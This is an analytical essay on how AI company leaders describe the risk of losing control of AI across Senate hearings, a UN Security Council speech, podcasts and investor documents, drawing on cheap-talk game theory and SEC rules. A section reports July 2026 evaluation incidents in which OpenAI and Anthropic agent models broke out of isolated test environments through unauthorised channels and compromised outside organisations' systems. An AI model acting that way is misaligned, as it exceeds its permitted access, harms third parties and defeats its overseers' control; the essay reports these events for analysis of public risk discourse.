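# How AI executives' talk of losing control of AI differs across podcasts, hearings and investor settings

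## Loss-of-control talk and the settings in which leaders speak

"Loss of control" means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop or reverse. The heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have talked about this possibility for more than a decade. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* includes a February 2015 post by Sam Altman, written almost a year before OpenAI formally existed, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Since then, he and his rivals have discussed loss of control on podcasts, before legislators, at summits and with investors, and what they say varies a good deal from one occasion to the next.

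Altman's talk of losing control of AI differed greatly between two of his appearances. On 23 September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). His written testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee in May 2025 barely mentioned the subject. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) has three sentences on safety in four pages. The closest he came to a warning was that the capabilities behind scientific breakthroughs "will also create new risk areas". Most of the rest concerned ChatGPT's users, falling prices and the need for more data centres.

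Diplomats heard the warning and senators did not, but the two quotations are not enough to tell whether the setting, the date or the political agenda made the difference. The occasions were sixteen months apart, and their agendas differed. The Senate hearing was titled *Winning the AI Race*, and its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened it by declaring that "America has to beat China" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers facing Altman as "largely friendly and deferential". France convened the UN meeting, and in his speech its foreign minister compared the state of AI to the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

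Something else had happened in between. OpenAI's own systems had broken into another company.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands themselves. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through channels they had no permission to use, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share AI models and code. A research model that OpenAI had never released was the main driver of the incident.

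OpenAI described the incident differently as it learned more. Its first notice, on 21 July, called it a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later, the company called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had by then concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had first emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the same technical document, reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs.

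After the first OpenAI notice, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major laboratory to report such incidents in one month.

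After these disclosures, executives who had discussed loss of control as a hypothesis in 2024 also had to answer for actual events, possibly at their own companies. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit the industry on 8 September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, according to the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. When Altman addressed the Security Council, the head of Hugging Face was on the same programme, and Mint quoted him telling the council, "We were attacked by AI."

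Not every statement after the incidents was alarmed. In early September, just before he addressed a gathering of technology ministers, Altman said he did not want to go "too doomer". "It has all gone quite well so far," he added, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He said this after the breach and less than three weeks before the UN speech.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

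People tend to use "AI risk" to mean three different things, and most confusion about what a leader has said comes from mixing them up.

Misuse is harm that people do by using AI as a tool that does what they want. Amodei gave the Security Council a standard example when he warned that AI could help "bioterrorists to create biological weapons", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

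A misaligned AI is a system whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. The Hugging Face breach is an example, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company while working on something else. If a criminal had told an agent to break in, the case would have been misuse, though the damage might have been identical.

Loss of control adds the condition that the people responsible cannot stop or reverse what the system is doing. A bill before the US House of Representatives would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In those terms, a developer has lost control if it tries one of these measures and the measure fails.

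A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, because someone may notice the problem and switch it off. The July incidents are borderline cases. Nobody stopped the agents in time, but both companies later worked out what had happened and began changing their tests. The agents were clearly misaligned, but this was a loss of control only in a weak and temporary sense, far from AI that nobody can stop.

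Other people make similar distinctions. According to the United Nations summary of the Security Council's September 2025 meeting on AI, one briefer separated "AI misuse by bad actors" from misalignment, and then listed loss of human control as a risk alongside malicious use and the concentration of power. Obsolete, however, describes misalignment simply as humanity losing control of a powerful AI, which makes misalignment and loss of control the same thing.

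In live speech, loss of control is easily confused with misuse. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about AI's downsides. He answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The presenter's voice-over then added, "Control, when it comes to disinformation and generating fake images." A viewer would have heard a warning about misuse, but Pichai's own sentence was about loss of control, and nothing in the quoted exchange shows that he meant only disinformation and fake images.

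Speakers themselves sometimes shift from the risk of AI taking control to the risk of a few people holding too much power. On Fox News in December 2024, an interviewer asked Altman what would happen if "the tool decides to take over". Altman replied that the internet and society as a whole are already smarter than any individual, and that people know how to deal with this as long as power stays reasonably evenly spread. His answer was about some humans dominating others, not about machines taking over. The shift is easy to make because "control" can refer to either risk. In an August 2026 podcast, Altman expressed concern about control of AI, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) shows that he meant control by a handful of companies. At the UN he distinguished the two risks, naming concentrated power as a second major risk after loss of control,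 according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*.

Executives' estimates and warnings can also cover more than loss of control. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. That estimate combined failures of the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI might provoke, and society's general inability to cope. His figure for loss of control alone must be lower, but he did not say by how much. When Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, called AI an "existential risk" in May 2023, he meant that very large numbers of people could be harmed or killed, and he emphasised bad actors.

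### The speakers and the occasions

Seven people supply most of the statements worth comparing:

- Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX.
- Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and of its parent company, Alphabet.
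- Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, the owner of Facebook. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".
- Satya Nadella heads Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer. "Runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem," he told CBS in February 2023.

AI executives speak in settings that differ in almost every way that might matter. Investor settings include the prospectus (in the United States, usually Form S-1), which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It lists "risk factors" that could hurt the business and its shareholders. In a roadshow, executives present the offering to investors in a series of meetings before the price is set. Once the company is listed, its executives hold an earnings call each quarter to present results and take analysts' questions. The table gives the typical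 case for each setting under US practice.

| Setting | Who listens | Who asks | How long the speaker has | Prepared words? | What a false or careless statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long interview or podcast | The public, especially the host's followers | One host, who can follow up | Often one to three hours | Mostly not | Bad headlines, and a clip that lasts for years |
| Congressional hearing | Legislators, reporters, the public | Legislators, in turns of a few minutes | A short opening, then a share of several hours | The opening yes, the answers no | Prosecution for a knowing falsehood; lawmakers' goodwill |
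| Summit | Ministers, diplomats, other executives | Often nobody, sometimes a moderator | Usually well under an hour | Mostly yes | Headlines and diplomatic offence |
| Prospectus | Investors and their lawyers | SEC staff, in writing | No clock; often hundreds of pages | Entirely; lawyers go over every line | Shareholder lawsuits and SEC action |
| Earnings call | Shareholders and analysts | Financial analysts | About an hour, with colleagues | The opening yes, the answers partly | A fall in the share price; securities lawsuits |
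| Share-sale event, including roadshows | Prospective investors | Fund managers, sometimes in private | Up to about an hour | Largely | Securities lawsuits, above all if the pitch contradicts the prospectus |
| Product launch | Customers, developers, reporters | Usually nobody | Minutes to an hour, nearly all on the product | Yes | Angry customers; consumer-protection complaints |

A podcast guest with two hours has far more time to explain a mechanism than a Senate witness does, even though the hearing is longer. The May 2025 Senate hearing lasted three and a half hours, by Paulo Carvao's count in an opinion article (2025), but Altman shared that time with three other witnesses and more than twenty senators. His keynote at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had a fifteen-minute slot, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026).

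Two occasions of the same kind can also differ greatly. The 2025 hearing was Altman's first appearance before Congress since May 2023, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture" among industry leaders, who now urged a hands-off approach. Both occasions were hearings, with the same format and much the same penalties. Who chairs a hearing and what topic the chair chooses may matter as much as the format in determining whether anyone mentions loss of control. Some occasions also fit two rows. In December 2024, for example, Altman gave an interview at the *New York Times* DealBook summit, a business conference.

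### Five questions to put to a statement

The claim that leaders are more alarmed in one setting than in another is hard to test because alarm is a matter of tone. The following questions are easier to answer from a transcript. They are an unvalidated reading aid for this comparison, not an established scale.

1. Does the speaker name a mechanism, that is, some account of how things would go wrong?
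2. Does he say how bad it would be?
3. Does he give a probability or a date?
4. Does he refer to his own company's models, or only to "AI"?
5. Did he volunteer the subject, or did someone ask?

Altman's UN warning does reasonably well on the first. In a passage quoted at length in indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*, he explained that AI might move so fast that people could no longer follow events or intervene. On severity, he said only that this "would obviously be terrible". The press accounts of the speech quote no probability or date, and the warning was about AI in general, with no mention of OpenAI's models. He raised the subject without being asked, but the meeting was about AI and international security, so it would have been odd to leave it out.

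On the same questions, Altman's 2025 written testimony differs less from the UN speech than the headlines would suggest. Its phrase "new risk areas" gives no mechanism or severity. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in many fields, during President Trump's time in office, but he gave no date for the danger. He did mention his own company's work, claiming that OpenAI "red-team[s] relentlessly" (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults), which reassures more than it warns. So the UN speech mainly added a mechanism and the plain words "lose control".

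Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is almost the reverse. It specifies a probability and a severity, combines several mechanisms, and answers a host who had asked for the number. He does not always give a figure when asked. In November 2024 he declined another interviewer's request for one, saying that he had never liked the term "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe.

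A statement can include a mechanism, a death toll and a date and still be entirely about misuse. Adding up the "yes" answers could therefore count misuse as loss of control, so the terms have to be defined first.

### Why explicit is not the same as candid

The first four questions measure how explicit a statement is, and the fifth records how it came about. None of them can establish whether the speaker was candid, meaning that his words matched what he believed. Explicitness can be judged from the transcript, but candour has to be inferred, and either can occur without the other. An executive may describe catastrophe in detail because he wants regulation, investment or a reputation for seriousness, while another may sincerely say something bland.

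Even people in the room can find it hard to tell whether an executive's fears about AI are sincere. In a passage of *Genius Makers* that Obsolete reproduces, the journalist Cade Metz describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house where Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears about superintelligence. Musk repeated the arguments he was making on television and told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz writes that no one could quite tell whether Musk believed it or was posturing. Musk was as explicit at the dinner as he was in public, which is mild evidence of sincerity, but he was also talking to a competitor.

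Altman told the ministers in early September 2026 that "we don't want to fall into the trap of blind optimism", nor into "doomerism". He repeated the sentence about blind optimism at the Security Council on 23 September. He may well believe it, but a line repeated word for word in two speeches is a prepared message, and it is better evidence of what OpenAI wants people to hear than of what Altman thinks in private.

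Remarks that a company tries to withdraw look more promising as evidence, but in one case they agreed with the speaker's public remarks about the danger of existing models. In May 2023 Humanloop, a firm that made tools for AI developers, published a summary of a conversation with Altman. According to the summary, he wanted regulation of future models but did not think existing ones were dangerous. A notice later replaced the post and attributed its removal to OpenAI. Obsolete suggests that the conversation may have been too candid for Altman's liking, but OpenAI could have had other reasons, such as protecting its product plans. That November Altman also told a public panel that "current models are fine".

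The companies' conduct is the other obvious check on their leaders' warnings. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies released new models in the days after Altman and Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases do not prove that the warnings were for show, because the two men had promised to slow down if they recognised a threat, and a company that judges its latest model safe can release it without breaking that promise. The releases would be stronger evidence if either man had said beforehand what would make him hold a model back.

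## The view that leaders say what serves them with each audience

Altman has warned diplomats about losing control of AI but barely mentioned it to senators, and the simplest explanation is that each message served him with its audience. Critics of the industry who hold this view disagree about which message is self-serving. On the downplaying account, leaders keep quiet about danger wherever talk of it would bring them stricter rules, nervous customers or less capital. On the promotion account, they use the warnings as a sales pitch.

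### Playing the danger down

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman in May 2023 and believed him when he asked for regulation. Altman returned to the Senate in 2025 and resisted regulation. Marcus (2025) then called him "phenomenal at reading the room, and telling people what they want to hear" in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*.

Marcus relies mostly on what Altman was doing elsewhere. While Altman was telling Congress that he supported rules, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and Altman once threatened to pull the company out of the EU. Marcus also points out that Altman used to present himself as working for health insurance and no equity, without disclosing that he held an indirect stake in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator.

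Other companies did the same. In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked a closed meeting made up mostly of technology chief executives whether government had a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, according to his account in the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. The following year Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which the journalist Garrison Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In testimony reported in *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, described a pattern to senators in which chief executives call for regulation in public and their lobbyists then try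 to kill or weaken the bills.

All of this concerns regulation, though, and someone can fear losing control of AI and still think a particular bill is bad. The closest thing to a direct link between regulation and the fear of losing control comes from the dinner at which Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his fears. According to Cade Metz's book, which Obsolete quotes, Zuckerberg "didn't want lawmakers and policy makers getting the impression" that companies like his would do the world harm. That gave him a motive to keep quiet about the danger, but he also thought the fears were overblown, so he may not have been hiding anything.

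The downplaying account is also somewhat too flexible. Marcus himself points out that between 2023 and 2025 Washington went from worrying aloud about AI to playing down its risks. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were asking for restraint again, and someone who agrees with Marcus can answer that the audience's mood had changed again after the July break-ins. The account will fit any statement if we work out what each audience wanted only after hearing what the leader said to it. Testing the account requires naming in advance an audience with which talk of danger would hurt the leader's interests.

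### Warnings as promotion

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, said in 2023 that OpenAI uses "very, very delicate phrasing". She said the company asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Her remarks appear in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. On this reading, a warning about future models lets a company look responsible without limiting the products it sells now.

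West also objected to the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. In another interview, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she called it "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits. Three years later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, as Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'* reports. The warnings may not have caused this deference, which is the kind West was worried about, since many in Johnson's party opposed AI regulation anyway.

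The other half of the promotion account is that warnings make the companies' products seem powerful, since a product that could end civilisation must be very capable. In a paper on open-source AI, West and co-authors argue that when OpenAI calls it dangerous to release powerful models openly, it "reasserts the power of their models" (quoted in a reader's comment under Lovely's article). The linguist Emily Bender calls the companies' alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC interview excerpted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

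In at least one case, a company made its model sound scarier than the facts warranted. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The report omits the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the episode. Companies publish these reports voluntarily, and the article suggests why one might make its own product look worse: "Perhaps because this is the best advertising money can't buy." The omission could also have come from haste.

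*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the benefits that critics attribute to talk of extinction. They say it makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, draws recruits who want important work, attracts investment, and gives executives influence over regulation. They add that it may lead to red tape that only large firms can afford. The paper doesn't measure any of these effects.

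The most sweeping recent version of this view is Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who spent decades saying that the evidence of harm was too thin, and with the nuclear industry, which always minimised the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril argues that in 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, talk of extinction made discrimination and deepfakes, the problems legislators were busy with, look small. He doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

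Critics on the left popularised this argument, but Lovely noted in December 2024 that two Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and the incoming vice-president, JD Vance, had advanced variants of it. It became common on the right after Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown in September 2026. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, and Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) report on Republicans in Congress who distrusted the motives behind the warnings. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that a slowdown that binds everyone would lock in the leading firms' advantage, because they already have the data centres, lawyers and political access to survive outside audits and federal approvals. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*,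 suggest a simpler motive, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending money rapidly and would spend less if they slowed down.

### What each account predicts about investors

The two accounts can both explain a warning at the UN or a bland answer in the Senate. They part company over investors.

If talk of danger hurts a company, a leader raising money should avoid it unless forced to discuss it, because an AI that its makers cannot control means lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers. If the talk works as advertising, investors should hear the strongest warnings of all, because they pay for powerful technology. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, puts the second view bluntly in *AI Could Be Dangerous*. He argues that by forecasting vanishing jobs, Altman is telling every investor on earth that "they cannot afford to miss this".

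Kinzinger's example is about jobs, and it applies poorly to loss of control. An employer might buy a machine that replaces half an office, but a machine that its owner cannot control is defective, even though it is also powerful. Someone who believes that job warnings are promotion can therefore still expect executives not to mention loss of control to fund managers.

Reports from 2026 conflict on whether AI executives softened their warnings as their companies prepared to go public. Technology Magazine's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Reverse Job Doom Narrative* describes both men softening their predictions about employment as their companies prepared to list at reported target valuations of a trillion dollars, and argues that with such listings at stake "stability is the sale". The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* relays a claim by the writer Cal Newport that investors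 have privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. This claim deserves little weight because it is anonymous and reported second-hand on a marketing blog. By contrast, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* notes that both companies renewed their calls for international restraint in June, at a "convenient moment", just as they announced preliminary applications to go public.

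These observations are about timing, and other things were happening at the same time. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in April Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while executives were facing personal attacks. Executives might speak more softly because they fear for their safety, not because of the share price.

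A better test is what leaders tell investors voluntarily, since a prospectus such as Anthropic's must list risks whether or not the company wants to mention them. This tests only the claim that talk of danger sells. Someone who thinks the warnings are mainly meant to steer regulation would expect them to be strongest in front of lawmakers, and silence towards investors would not contradict that view.

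### Cheap talk with two audiences

Economists have a model of a speaker who wants different things from different listeners. It deals with "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Much of what AI leaders say about danger fits this description. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* says that calling for international coordination "costs nothing" and that the real commitments are the share sales and product launches, though it allows that both companies may mean what they say. Outsiders can't easily check the claims either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so leaders often warn about progress that nobody else can see.

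Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modeled a speaker with two audiences. The speaker knows which of two states the world is in, and the listeners don't. Each audience chooses between two actions based on what it believes, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each. He can talk to either audience alone or to both in public. Listeners can rely on him only if, in each state, he does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying.

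To apply this to AI, suppose a leader knows whether the danger is high or low. His payoff is zero whenever he says "low" and his listeners believe him. If he says "high" and lawmakers believe him, his payoff from them is +2 when the danger is high, perhaps because he gains standing and useful rules, and −1 when it is low, because he has brought needless regulation on himself. He therefore tells the truth when lawmakers are his only audience.

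Investors react to "high" in the same way whether or not it is true. The table shows the effect on a public statement for three different reactions.

| What investors add if they believe "high" | His total for "high" if danger is high | His total for "high" if danger is low | What he says in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 | "Low", whatever the truth |
| −1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | The truth |
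| +2 | 2 + 2 = +4 | −1 + 2 = +1 | "High", whatever the truth |

The top row is the downplaying account. Investors dislike hearing "high" so much that a leader would lose by warning even when the danger is real, so no leader says it in public. The bottom row is the promotion account, in which every leader says "high" and the warning therefore carries no information. Farrell and Gibbons call both cases "subversion", because the presence of one audience prevents honest communication that was possible with the other.

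In the middle row, investors dislike warnings only mildly, and the leader tells the truth even though he is just as selfish as before. Farrell and Gibbons call this "one-sided discipline". If he spoke to investors alone, he would always say "low" and they would learn nothing, but he tells the truth in public because lawmakers are also listening. With the lawmakers' reactions fixed as above, he is truthful in public for any investor reaction between −2 and +1. So anyone who argues that a leader's financial interest distorts what he says has to show that the interest is large enough to outweigh his other interests.

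A speaker who would lie to each of two audiences separately can become honest when he addresses both at once. Suppose he always wants lawmakers to believe the danger is high and investors to believe it is low. If lawmakers believe it is high, he gains 3 when that is true and 1 when it is false. If investors believe it is high, he loses 2 either way. In private he tells each audience what suits him. In public, saying the danger is high gains him 1 overall if it is true and loses him 1 if it is false, so he tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. It has reason to overstate its finances to its bankers and understate them to its union, so a public statement to both may be credible.

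The model also poses a problem for the promotion account. Sensible investors who know that every leader would say "high" should ignore the word and act on what they already believed. The warning can therefore raise money only if some investors are credulous. Likewise, "low" in the top row should reassure nobody.

Farrell and Gibbons's model deliberately leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to someone who gives interviews for a decade. It also assumes that lying carries no penalty in itself, which fits a podcast far better than a prospectus. Even in the middle row, listeners might ignore everything the leader says, and then he has no reason to be informative. Farrell and Gibbons think this unlikely when both audiences start from the same presumption, since he could point out that he gains from their belief only if he is telling the truth. The model also has only two states of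 the world, while there are more than two levels of danger. In the model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, but McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type of speaker and found cases where that fails.

### The chiefs who do not warn

Lovely disputes the promotion account by pointing out how few technology leaders warn of extinction. When he wrote, in December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and they accounted for half the growth of the S&P 500 share index over the previous two years. If talk of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have been the most eager to talk about it. Musk was the only current head of a big technology company Lovely could find who said outright that AI posed an existential risk.

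Most of the others expressed little concern, as one would expect of corporate executives. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI "will astound us all", and did not mention extinction. Jassy's letter is a small piece of evidence that executives play down the risk to investors, but it could also reflect simple optimism.

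Jensen Huang's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that fear sells AI. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that train large models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Yet he told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". The July 2026 incidents do not seem to have changed his view. RedState's *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026) reproduces a post from that September in which Nvidia gave his position as moving "as fast as we can", with rigorous testing and safeguards.

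This refutes the idea that the whole industry conspires to frighten people. It is weaker against the claim that particular companies do, because companies sell different things. Nvidia profits from every buyer of chips, whatever the buyer believes about the future, while a laboratory that sells the most advanced models might gain from rules that only it can meet. A reader made roughly this point in a comment on Lovely's article, using Microsoft as the example. Its subsidiary GitHub defended open-source AI while its partner OpenAI argued against releasing powerful models openly, and each position suited the business that took it.

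Lovely has better evidence on the laboratories themselves. Altman's 2015 warning dates from before he had a product or investors to please, and he gave such warnings less often as OpenAI came closer to profitability. In 2023 he thought we were "heading towards the best world ever", and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the job market. Amodei also published a long and hopeful essay that autumn, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". If warnings were bringing in money, it would be odd for both men to tone them down in these years. The trend fits the downplaying account better, though Lovely allows that the men may have changed their minds. He also offers useful, though insider, testimony from an unnamed employee of one of the companies, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found the concern usually genuine.

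### Whether the warnings have the effects that critics allege

Even if leaders warn about AI to gain an advantage, the warnings may not give them one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses an argument closely related to the promotion account, which it calls the Distraction Argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future as well. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

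They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors, and the rush that followed alarmed people about the risk. Funding and talk of extinction would then rise together without either causing the other.

They also use the example of the tobacco industry, but to argue the opposite of what Kayser-Bril does. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates about their products while minimising the danger. Executives therefore seem to get attention whether they play risks up or down, and their money and position explain this better than anything they say about extinction. On companies' attempts to steer discussion, they cite whistleblowers who complained to the SEC that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff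 from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that thought danger was good publicity would have little reason to do that. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on present-day problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". I don't take that as proof that the effects are absent, since the authors looked at public examples and did not ask investors why they invested. One of them also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. And they assess effects, whereas the promotion account is partly about motives, and an executive can give a warning to increase sales even if it doesn't work.

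OpenAI's opposition to the California bill is evidence against the stronger form of the regulatory argument. The bill concerned catastrophic risk and the largest models, which is where, on West's reading, OpenAI had been asking for regulation to fall. If the company wanted such rules and hoped to shut out smaller rivals, it should have supported the bill. A weaker version of the argument is still possible. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* suggests that companies can propose sweeping policies that they know will go nowhere "and still claim they warned Washington". PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) relays Axios reporting that, by October 2026, executives knew regulation had no chance of passing yet and wanted to shape the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster.

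### Why tailor a message that anyone can replay?

Almost everything these leaders say is on video within hours. If every listener saw every recording, a calculating leader would say the same thing everywhere. Self-interest can therefore explain why leaders' statements vary by setting only if their audiences remain partly separate.

Inattention among listeners is one possible explanation. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) ran the Farrell and Gibbons game in a laboratory with 48 Princeton students, who played for money. The sender knew which of two states was true and sent a message to one receiver or to two at once. Adding a second receiver changed the senders' honesty as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons, but the receivers adjusted correctly in eight. Receivers tended to think about their own relationship with the sender and to "partially ignore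 the other receiver".

An investor who makes the same mistake will watch a leader's Senate testimony and forget that the leader was talking to senators. But the students got better with practice, and fund managers have had a lot of it. I suspect inattention matters more for the general public than for professionals.

Leaders can also tailor their message by leaving things out. If a chief executive doesn't repeat a warning on an earnings call, the omission doesn't contradict his speech at the UN and leaves no clip to play back. Careful wording can also let the same sentence reassure different audiences. When OpenAI asks for rules on models above a threshold, a worried legislator hears a request for regulation, and an investor hears that the regulation won't affect current products.

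Leaders can easily tailor what they say to each audience, but their frightening statements also reach people they weren't meant for. Kinzinger traces much of the public backlash against data centres to two years of alarming talk from the industry. The State of AI cites a Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent in a year. Nobody has shown how much of that rise the executives caused, and people's experience with the products may also have caused much of it.

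## The view that rules and questions make the difference

An executive can sound different in every setting without tailoring his message. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his company will lose control of an AI system within ten years, and he never changes his mind or lies about it. The company's prospectus describes the danger at length, because shareholders could sue if it were left out. On an earnings call, analysts ask him how much the company will spend on data centres next year. At a hearing, senators ask him about China. A podcast host who has worried about AI for years then questions him about that danger for forty minutes. A reader comparing the four records would probably doubt that they reflected a single opinion.

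On this view, what executives say depends on the subjects other people raise and the legal consequences of leaving something out. The legal part is easier to check because the rules are public. Some rules give executives a reason to warn, while others give them a reason to keep quiet or stay vague.

### What a company must tell buyers of its shares

A company's prospectus must satisfy Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what filings must contain. As Corporate Compliance Insights quotes it, Item 105 requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky", and discourages them from listing risks that could apply to any company. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. An AI laboratory whose models have broken into other organisations would struggle to argue that loss of control is immaterial,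 or that every company faces it.

If a company's risk discussion runs past 15 pages, it must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front, according to the text of the rule in the National Law Review. The SEC introduced this requirement in 2020 because risk sections had become so long. It didn't work very well. The commission's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, complained that many companies added a summary but kept their long lists, and that many large companies' lists grew. He voted in 2005 to extend risk factors to annual reports, expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", and now calls the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

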